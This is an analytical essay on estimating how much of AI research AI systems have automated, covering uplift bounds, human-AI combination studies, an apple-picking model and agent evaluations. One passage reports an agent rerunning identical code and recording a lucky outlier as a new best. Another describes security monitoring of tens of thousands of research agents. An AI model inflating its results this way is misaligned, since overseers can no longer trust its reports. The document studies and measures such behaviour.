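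AI can have taken over at most 33 percent of the old work at an uplift of 1.5, 50 percent at an uplift of 2, and 75 percent at an uplift of 4. These limits come from an illustrative derivation that starts from Cunningham and Whitfill's definition of uplift on old tasks, but the step to f isn't theirs. The derivation's main advantage is that it doesn't require σ, because it concerns the time needed for a fixed list of tasks and not the value of what people produce.

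METR's first randomized trial shows what happens when premise 3 is false. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, so the formula gives a limit of −19 percent, which is impossible for a share. AI must have slowed the developers down on at least some of the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed its staff in August 2025, and some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. If people take 20 percent longer on the work they still do themselves, an uplift of 1.5 allows f to be as high as 44 percent instead of 33 percent.

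### Allowing for review time

Premise 2 is also too strict for most delegated work, because people spend time specifying and checking it. Let d be the share of the old work that people delegate to AI, and s the fraction of its former human time that this work still takes. Someone who used to spend ten hours on a task, and now spends three on instructions and checks, has s = 0.3. The old work then takes at most (1 − d)H + s·d·H hours, which gives

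d ≤ (1 − 1/U)/(1 − s)

| Uplift on old tasks (U) | Limit if s = 0 | Limit if s = 0.1 | Limit if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | none |
| 12 | 92% | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it sets no limit. This happens whenever s is greater than 1/U. The limit is most useful at the modest uplifts measured in trials, because at the larger uplifts that AI companies' staff now report, even a little review time removes it.

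A task with s = 0.3 belongs in d but not in f, so d is the broader quantity.

There is little direct evidence on s. In an Epoch AI survey of workers, respondents used 66 percent of AI outputs with minor revisions or none, including 6 percent with no changes, and made larger revisions to another 27 percent. These figures can't be converted directly into hours, because even an output that nobody changes takes time to request and read. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved.

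### Which uplift to use

Overestimating U makes the limit looser but leaves it valid, while underestimating it can put the limit below the true share. Self-reports tend to overstate gains, so they are safer for setting a limit than a trial that misses the tasks on which AI helps most. The uplift of 1.22 for returning developers in METR's second trial would limit f to 18 percent, but the true share could well be higher, because the tasks these developers held back probably include the ones AI could do almost entirely on its own.

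Uplift in value can also replace U. Under the assumptions that order the three uplifts, it is at least as high as the uplift on old tasks, so the resulting limit is looser but still valid. The medians of 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey would put the upper limit on f at 29 to 50 percent for the median respondent.

The median uplift among researchers doesn't limit the share of a whole laboratory's work that AI could have taken over. Suppose that AI does all the old work of four researchers out of ten and none of the work of the other six. The median uplift is 1, which would put the limit at zero, although AI has taken over 40 percent of the work. The laboratory has to add up everyone's hours instead. The old work used to take ten researchers and now takes six, so the uplift is 1.67 and the limit is 40 percent.

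### Work that AI has taken over and work that it could do

The limit applies only to the share of research that people have delegated to AI. An uplift of 1.5 would show that AI can't do more than a third of research only if people already delegated everything AI could do without them. Suppose AI could do all of a laboratory's research, but the researchers have so far given it only a tenth. Uplift is then 1.11 and the limit is 10 percent, which is correct for the share they have delegated, even though AI could do the other 90 percent too.

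People keep some work for themselves for reasons other than what AI can do. Engineers whom Anthropic interviewed were less likely to use Claude for tasks they were excited about or expected to finish in under ten minutes. One said he knew his team's code so well that explaining it to Claude would take longer than doing the work himself. Adoption also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The models also improved over those months, but uplift in January could have been low partly because researchers hadn't yet learned what to delegate.

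The share of work people think they could delegate is a separate quantity, which surveys sometimes ask about. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey of roughly 9,700 users. About 33 percent thought AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent put the share at 60 to 90 percent, and 4 percent thought Claude could do their entire job. About half of users therefore chose at least 30 percent, which is less than the headline suggests. Nobody tested these opinions. Even if a user is right that AI could do 60 percent of their job, their uplift may still be close to 1.1 if they have handed over only 10 percent.

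### The missing lower bound

An uplift of 2 doesn't imply that AI has taken over any of the work. If every researcher uses AI to read, code and write twice as fast, but still takes part in all of the work, uplift is 2 and f is zero.

Let a be the factor by which AI speeds people up on the work they still do. Then

U = a/(1 − f), so f = 1 − a/U

An uplift of 4 is consistent with f = 75 percent if a is 1, 50 percent if a is 2, and 0 percent if a is 4. If we knew that AI assistance never more than doubles a person's speed, an uplift of 4 would imply that AI had taken over at least half of the old work. But there is no obvious ceiling on a. An engineer who spends ten minutes directing an agent through a task that used to take ten hours is still taking part in the task, but is 60 times as fast.

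So a large uplift doesn't show that AI has automated much of the research. Taken at face value, the uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026 is consistent with any f from zero to 92 percent, and people still controlled the research at the time, according to The Indian Express. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

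A study that reported human time separately for each old task would give f more directly, since it would show which tasks no longer take any human time.

### Does a person with AI do at least as well as AI alone?

Another argument tries to use augmentation data to limit what AI could do by itself:

1. A person with AI can hand over the whole task and submit the result unchanged.
2. The person can tell when this would give a better result than getting involved.
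3. In those cases, the person does hand it over.

If people with AI always did at least as well as AI alone, their performance in a trial would be an upper limit on what AI could do unaided, and a disappointing trial would be good evidence that AI was far from replacing researchers.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute when the task is well defined and the AI can attempt all of it. It supports a claim about the best possible use of AI, since someone who always submitted the AI's answer would do as well as the AI. The other two premises are about how people actually behave, and there is a good deal of evidence against them.

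*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

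When people alone did better than AI alone, the two together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at deciding when to trust it.

They describe one study that used the same design for several tasks, two of which make the problem for forecasters clear.

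| Accuracy | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |

People made the results worse on the reviews but were essential on the birds. An augmentation trial would have missed this difference, because it would have recorded only the rows for people alone and people with AI. The gains would have been 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, and a forecaster might have guessed that people were still needed for both.

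These experiments took place before companies had agents that could write and test code for hours, and they differ from AI research in other ways. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On tasks that involved creating something, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. Writing code is closer to these tasks, while choosing which experiment to run is closer to the decision tasks, on which combinations did worse. The review also left out any task that people or AI couldn't do alone, which would exclude a lot of research.

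More recent evidence doesn't support the argument either. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial could ignore AI when it was allowed, so by the same reasoning they should have worked at least as fast as without it. They were slower, but believed they had been faster. In IBM's article on the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, one of the developers, Quentin Anthony, compares AI to a button that might solve everything at once. He says people keep pressing it even when the chance of success is about 1 percent, because that is more pleasant than doing the work. A person who misjudges AI in this way will also misjudge when to give it a task.

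Judgments about research directions may be following the same pattern as the hotel reviews. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared the next steps researchers chose in research sessions with those its models proposed. The best model's proposal beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. A researcher who could always tell which step was better would outperform the model, but one who always followed their own judgment would now usually take the worse step. The comparison doesn't show which of the two cases is closer to how researchers actually choose.

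### Many agents at once

A person with perfect judgment who works with AI could match AI alone on every task and still complete far fewer tasks. Suppose a task takes an agent an hour, and takes a person six minutes to specify and check. In an eight-hour day, the person can hand over 80 tasks, which keeps ten agents busy. If a laboratory has the chips for a thousand agents and they can work without people, they complete 8,000 tasks in the same eight hours, 100 times as many.

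The hand-over argument leaves this out because it covers only one task at a time. A supporter could reply, correctly, that the person should hand over the whole project at once, including choosing the tasks and checking the work. But that would remove the person from the work, so measurements of people working with AI would no longer be relevant.

Laboratories already run enough agents for the difference to matter. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company's monitoring systems analyzed more than a billion of their decisions that month. At one second per decision, people would have needed about 278,000 hours to check them all, which is a full month's work for more than 1,600 people. Instead, automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts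 a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of those.

That monitoring is for security, and it doesn't tell us how carefully staff read the research their agents produce.

### Delegation at Anthropic and OpenAI

Surveys and internal records at AI companies allow a rough check of the bounds. The average gain of 50 percent in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* would limit the automated share to 33 percent, and more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. The two figures are compatible, but this is a weak test because respondents reported what they could delegate, not what they had delegated, and could answer only in bands of 20 percentage points. Anthropic adds that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check.

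The same people used Claude in 59 percent of their work. If the whole gain came from that work and was a gain on old tasks, the work still took about 44 percent of its former human time. If both figures instead refer to the tasks people do now, it took 54 percent. Either way, Claude was far from automating half of the work, even though people used it for more than half. Staff also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and this new work doesn't count toward f.

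Anthropic has since begun to publish an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

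Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The index therefore gives no evidence that f is above zero. The 26 percent is closer to d, the delegated share, and a person still supervises all of it.

These figures are well within the upper bound, and they also show why there is no lower bound. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff said AI raised their output about fourfold. With that uplift, AI could have taken over up to 75 percent of the old work, but Claude had led less than 1 percent a month earlier. By the summer, staff using Mythos 5 reported an uplift of about 6. Even if the 26 percent of work that Claude led in August had needed no human time, that alone would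 give an uplift of only 1.35. To reach 6, people would have to be 4.4 times as fast at everything else. Some may be that fast, but it seems more likely that staff overestimate their gains or count tasks they would never have done before.

This comparison is approximate because the index covers the work Anthropic does now. New work, such as dashboards that nobody used to build, could raise the index a lot without changing f.

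OpenAI has published different measurements, which mostly bear on s. It used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours of human work involved at least one human intervention. The tasks without an intervention still needed somebody to request them.

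The number of interventions doesn't show how long they took. If a person spends 40 minutes in total specifying, correcting and checking a six-hour task, s is 0.11. Delegating half of the old work at that value of s would give an uplift of at least 1.8, fairly close to the 2 that full automation of the same half would give. If the person has to follow the agent's work for three hours, s is 0.5 and the uplift might be only 1.33. Both cases could appear in OpenAI's data as one intervention. The data also don't show whether the agents would have failed without help, because OpenAI didn't compare them with agents that got none.

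OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent-workday replaced a human workday on the old tasks, f would be 76 percent. But an agent may spend a day on something that would take a person ten minutes, or on a duplicate attempt that the researcher throws away. Converting the figure into a share of human work requires knowing how much human work an agent-workday replaces, which OpenAI doesn't report.

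The decline of office hours at OpenAI is a smaller observation, but it may come closer to showing actual replacement. Several teams used to hold these sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The people who used to give that help no longer spend any time on it, although researchers still spend time describing their problems to an agent. High-level planning, by contrast, made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

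### Why employers may keep people on tasks AI could do

Even after slow adoption has passed, d may stay below what AI can do, and s above zero, for an economic reason. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree. A firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people do whatever the AI can't do reliably. Each improvement in accuracy takes more data, larger models and more computing than the one before, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. The firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labor it saves.

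Suppose a task costs a firm $100 in labor, and the firm can buy AI to handle a larger or smaller share of it.

| Share handled by AI | Cost of AI | Remaining labor | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten firms share the AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 80% | $10 | $20 | $30 | $21 |
| 95% | $20 | $5 | $25 | $7 |
| 99% | $50 | $1 | $51 | $6 |
| 100% | $150 | $0 | $150 | $15 |

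A single firm does best with AI that handles 95 percent of the task. Full automation is possible, but it would cost more than using no AI. If ten firms share the cost, each does best with AI that handles 99 percent. If a thousand firms share it, full automation becomes the cheapest choice, at 15 cents per firm.

Li and colleagues calibrate their model with 420 tasks that involve computer vision, a survey of 3,778 experts on the accuracy each task requires, and data on how accuracy improves with more training. They find that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share is much higher if a provider can spread the cost of one system over the whole economy. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement rather than just a stage on the way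 to full automation.

How far this applies to AI research is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that language models have similar costs, but they measured only computer vision, where each task is a set of classifications with a required accuracy. A research agent's mistakes often do little harm. For example, most of the 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried were useless, but a test rejected them. AI companies' researchers also benefit from model accuracy that millions of customers help to pay for. However, Li and colleagues' model predicts less automation for complex tasks with many parts, and much research consists of such tasks.

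The model also values the last improvement in accuracy only by the labor it saves. This is reasonable for a firm with a fixed amount of work, since going from 95 to 100 percent saves at most $5. But for a laboratory that wants as much research as possible, removing the last few minutes of review would also lift the limit on how many agents it can use. Such a laboratory might pay far more for full automation than the labor savings justify, at least if it had enough experimental compute to use the extra agents.

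## What agents working alone reveal

How much a laboratory should pay to remove people from a task depends on what its agents achieve without them. Trials of assisted people don't measure this, but tests of agents working alone can measure how much research an agent produces per dollar, how quickly that return falls as spending grows, and where more spending stops helping. An agent that easily beats people on the first $100 may make no further progress after $1,000. Forecasts of automated research depend mostly on results at high spending, since they assume that laboratories will run agents on an enormous scale.

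### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, whose model differs from both families of replacement model, compare research to picking apples from a tree. Each apple is an improvement that nobody has found yet. A person can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only the lower ones. After some spending, the share of apples still on the tree is

apples remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

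Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H is spending on people, and x_A is spending on agents. The rates r_H and r_A are how quickly a unit of spending on each finds apples that are still there. The first term counts the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose the agent can reach half of the apples (λ = 0.5), and that r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1, with spending measured in thousands of dollars. Then $1,000 of human work finds about 10 percent of the remaining apples, while $1,000 of agent work finds 63 percent of the remaining apples that the agent can reach.

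| Spending | Apples picked by an agent alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 43% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $7,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

The agent finds more than three times as much as the person for the first $1,000, but the person overtakes it at just under $7,000. Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring an agent's ability by how much professional work it takes to catch up with the agent at equal cost. Their rough estimates for optimization problems in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month.

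### Why two agents aren't worth two people

For $7,000, an agent or a person working alone picks half of the apples. If a laboratory spends $14,000 on two agents for the same tree, they still pick only half, because the first agent finds nearly everything that agents can reach. Two people pick 75 percent, and so do a person and an agent. Adding one agent to a person therefore helps as much as adding a second person, but adding another agent after that would contribute almost nothing.

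Rearranging the equation shows why:

apples remaining = e^(−r_H·x_H) · [1 − λ(1 − e^(−r_A·x_A))]

People leave a share e^(−r_H·x_H) of the apples, and agents then reduce that share, multiplying it by the factor in square brackets. The factor starts at 1 and never falls below 1 − λ, so in the example even unlimited spending on agents would only halve the share that people leave.

An agent of this kind provides help worth a fixed amount of human work, so its uplift shrinks as projects get larger. With unlimited help from the agent, $7,000 of human work achieves what would cost nearly $14,000 without it, an uplift of 2. On a project with $70,000 of human work, the agent still saves only about $6,900, and the uplift is 1.1. If research works like this, trials with short tasks will overstate how much agents speed up long projects.

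The agent isn't a perfect substitute for people either, since the rate at which it replaces them keeps falling. The first $1,000 spent on the agent replaces $3,800 of human work, the second replaces $1,900, and the fifth only about $110. A laboratory should therefore spend on the agent first and switch to people once an extra dollar finds as much either way, which happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1−λ)r_H)]

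This is about $2,200 in the example. With a budget of $10,000, a laboratory that spends $2,200 on the agent and the rest on people picks 75 percent of the apples, compared with 63 percent if it spends everything on people. With a budget of $100,000, it would still spend only $2,200 on the agent. The formula N = K · C^γ has no such limit, because doubling inference compute always doubles AI labor.

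A better model raises λ and brings new apples within reach. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of agents to cause a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. Measured progress may look smoother, partly because companies release models often and human discoveries can open up new work for agents.

When agents work on AI research itself, each jump could also help cause the next. Suppose that reaching one point higher exposes 2 percent of all the apples, and that each 1 percent harvested raises the next model's reach by 0.6 points. Each extra point of reach then adds 1.2 points in the next generation, and progress sustains itself without people. If reaching one point higher exposed only 1 percent of the apples, the next gain would be 0.6 points, and the gains would keep shrinking with each generation. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version of the model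 only as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured either number.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, illustrates the difference between low and high apples. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new optimization method contributed by humans, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the AI systems' improvements saved about 1 percent each, and one of these replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library. Low apples can still be valuable. Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity by finding a better way to schedule jobs.

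### What the model omits

The apple-picking model leaves out AI that assists people, which would raise r_H. Cunningham and Shetty expect replacement to matter more than assistance in the long run, but they don't know which matters more now. Both could happen at once, in which case a laboratory's records would show people getting faster while agents completed the easy tasks.

The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, although experiments need chips. This matters for measuring r_A because agents often find improvements by trying many things. If an agent uses $10 of inference and runs $100 worth of experiments, its output per dollar is one eleventh of what it would be if only inference were counted. Including the cost of experiments would therefore improve the relative performance of people who think longer and run fewer experiments.

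The model defines a low apple as whatever the agent can pick, so it predicts the shape of the curve but not which research is within reach. Researchers therefore have to measure λ separately for each kind of problem. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where ideas are cheap to test. They guess that agents will do less well at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, where finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

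### Agents and people under time limits

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to compare the two curves. It gave agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, with time limits and automatic scoring. Agents improved faster at first and then leveled off, while people kept improving. Cunningham and Shetty point out that this is roughly the shape their model predicts. Agents in 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the level at which they stopped improving is only of historical interest.

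More recent comparisons mostly come from system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sets thresholds that it considers equivalent to a given number of hours of human work.

| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Threshold | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.55 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 52 times | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
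| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot (score) | 30.9 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Writing a novel compiler (complex tests passed) | 77% | 90% | 40 hours |

The model passed every threshold of 4 or 8 hours and two of the three 40-hour thresholds. It missed the third, a 300-fold speedup of a kernel (a low-level program that runs on AI chips). Cunningham and colleagues, who also looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, find that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but have low pass rates on complex debugging.

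These results are impressive, but each threshold is a single point on the human curve. In the example above, a comparison with $5,000 of human work would show the agent clearly ahead, but not that the person was about to overtake it. The scores also can't be extrapolated into hours. A 52-fold speedup is 13 times the threshold for 4 to 8 hours of work, but it isn't necessarily equivalent to 13 times as many hours, because the person's next improvements might come much faster or much more slowly. Anthropic gave these scores no weight in deciding whether the model could replace its researchers.

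An outside group gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five insights behind the solution, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They thought the model missed the fifth partly because it had little time for experiments, but the insight may also have been beyond its ability. To tell which, they would have to run the model again with more time.

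A larger budget can also create the appearance of progress. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimizing a program. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. The stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. A plot of the best score so far would show a small gain, although the agent had found no improvement.

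### One model on open-ended and scored research

The problems on RE-Bench and in the system cards all have automatic scores. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without such scores. They obtained two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each paper, an agent received the central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

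The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail wrongly expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them, and wrote papers reporting that nothing had worked.

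More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5, and the other had dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. In a repeat of the second project, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults. Spending did matter at the low end, where earlier pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced work so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send it to the authors.

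This failure doesn't quite fit the apple-picking model, which assumes that an agent with enough money finds everything within its reach. These agents may have abandoned some ideas that they could have made to work. An agent's measured stopping point may therefore show when it gives up, and better instructions or software might change that. Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their agents' setup after the pilots, including by having a newer model rewrite it, with limited success.

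The evidence is strong for these two papers but thin beyond them. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some team members disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also could not use Anthropic's strongest model for this study, because the company limits its use for frontier AI research. Most importantly for a comparison with people, nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days. The original authors had worked for months, and an experienced researcher with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection.

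The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each with about half an hour of training on one chip, and sharing their results. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's behavior and perfect behavior.

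For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety developed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, each spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in inference, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

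Chen and colleagues, for good reasons, don't treat those figures as a direct comparison, although they make agents look about nine times as cheap. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs after every result. The scoring added to this disadvantage. It used a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that made no difference on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. An agent could see the zero and correct the method. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. Results on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw confirm that their methods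 worked, but not by how much they beat the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring what people add when they compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, which is decent evidence that a human idea at the outset adds little on problems of this kind. People had still chosen the problems, built the benchmarks and written the literature that all of the agents read, so the result doesn't show that agents could do without people altogether. In a single test without the literature review, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. Also, nobody stayed with a run to redirect it, although researchers who work with AI routinely do this.

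Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because the agent had used that same audit as its target, the 65 percent may overstate how well the training would work outside it.

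Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in the main tests of both studies, so differences between models can't explain the gap in their results. The agent could reach most of what mattered when it could check within the hour, against a benchmark, whether a method had worked, but very little when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. A single value of λ for "AI research" would therefore mislead. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving known scores, their two rejections matter less than they seem to.

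### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same research at several levels of AI spending. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had all three groups, but few involved anything like research. Among recent studies of research, the one by Chen and colleagues comes closest. It includes agents alone, agents that start from a human idea, and people who can't test their ideas.

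The apple-picking example shows what such an experiment could reveal. Suppose each person works for $7,000.

| Spending on AI | Apples picked by AI alone | Apples picked by a person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 32% | 66% |
| $3,000 | 48% | 74% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 75% |

An ordinary uplift trial would fill in only the top right cell and one of the cells below it. If AI could speed people up but do no research by itself, the right-hand column might look the same, but the middle column would be all zeros. If AI could do all of the research by itself, the middle column would reach 95 percent at $3,000. The difference between the two columns, which the hand-over argument did not use, shows what the person contributes at each level of spending. It would shrink to zero on tasks where people were no longer needed.

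The spending data that Cunningham and colleagues want from laboratories would serve the same purpose. They also propose a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. METR's pilot with two models of different strength resembles that trial. METR could take a step toward the full design by having agents work alone on its fine-tuning script, with the same chips the human participants had.

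A small version would be affordable. It could use 20 research problems, eight-hour sessions at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, and AI budgets of $10, $100 and $1,000. Paying one person per problem to work without AI and one to work at each AI budget would cost $96,000. The AI for those people and for the agents working alone would cost another $44,000. Chips for experiments would be extra, and every group would need the same allowance. Graders shouldn't know who did the work, and they should remeasure the winning result so that a lucky run doesn't count as a discovery. The problems would have to include open-ended questions as well as scored ones. Recruiting people willing to work without AI would be hard, as METR found.

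Eight hours may also be too short to show whether people overtake an agent. If the agent can do what takes a person a month, the people in the experiment must work for longer than a month to show this. At $150 an hour, paying one group to spend 160 hours, about a month of work, on each of 20 problems would cost $480,000, and the cost would rise with every model that can do longer tasks.

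## From assisted research to research without people

Until somebody runs such an experiment, modelers have to fit their parameters to laboratories where people still do part of the research, then apply them to laboratories where people do none. Kwa's formula for researcher uplift shows how that can go wrong. In his main case, it multiplies the square root of the code that researchers produce by the square root of their other work. If all the researchers left, the second factor would fall to zero, and so would research output, even with a thousand times as much code. This result reflects the formula's assumption that only people do the other work, not a finding about AI. That assumption is a reasonable simplification while people are there.

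A task model can describe the shift to research without people, because AI's share of the tasks can rise to 1. But it is hard to tell from today's uplift how large that share already is.

### One uplift, several automated shares

Suppose that research consists of complementary tasks of equal weight, that AI has taken over a share f of them, and that AI labor is so plentiful that these tasks never hold up the rest. People divide their time among the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1−f) times as many hours as before. If the tasks combine in fixed proportions, research output grows by exactly that factor. If σ is higher, output grows by more, because plenty of automated work makes up for some of the shortage elsewhere. For any σ below 1,

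uplift in value = (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

This follows from the CES formula. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the sum of r^ρ. The human tasks add (1−f) · [L/(1−f)]^ρ, where L is total human labor. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives L multiplied by the uplift.

| σ between tasks | Automated share that gives an uplift of 2 | Uplift at f = 90% | Uplift at f = 99% |
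|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 | 10,000 |

An uplift of 2 could therefore mean that AI has taken over half of the tasks or only 29 percent of them. Once AI has taken over 90 percent, the predicted uplift is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Jones derives the same kind of limit for machines of unlimited ability. In his example with σ = 0.5, AI does 90 percent of the research tasks that people do now, and progress becomes at most 225 times as fast. This limit is higher than 100 because a third of the research budget in the example already goes to machines. Those machines also become infinitely productive, which raises the limit by a further factor of 2.25.

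### Recovering σ from two uplifts

In the equal-task example, a second measurement would settle which row applies. If AI does its share without any human time, and people are no faster at the rest, the uplift on old tasks is 1/(1−f). This is the case in which the upper bound on f is exact. Substituting it into the formula for value gives

U_value = U_old^(1/(1−σ)), so σ = 1 − ln(U_old)/ln(U_value)

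If a laboratory's old tasks now take half as much human time and it produces four times as much value, σ is 1 − ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. If the value has only doubled, σ is zero.

This works only if AI labor is plentiful. The rows below describe the earlier laboratory, which had 100 researchers and a true σ of 0.5 and handed half of its tasks to agents. Its uplift on old tasks is 2 in every row.

| AI workers | Uplift in value | σ according to the formula |
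|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.50 |

With 100 agents, the automated tasks still limit output, and the formula mistakes this for strict complementarity.

Ordinary assistance causes a similar error. If AI makes people twice as fast at every task but takes over none of them, both uplifts are 2 and the formula gives σ = 0, whatever the true value of σ is. An analyst who knew how much faster people had become at the tasks they still do could correct for this by dividing both uplifts by that factor before using the formula. A shortage of chips for experiments also lowers the estimate by holding back value, while exaggerated reports of value raise it.

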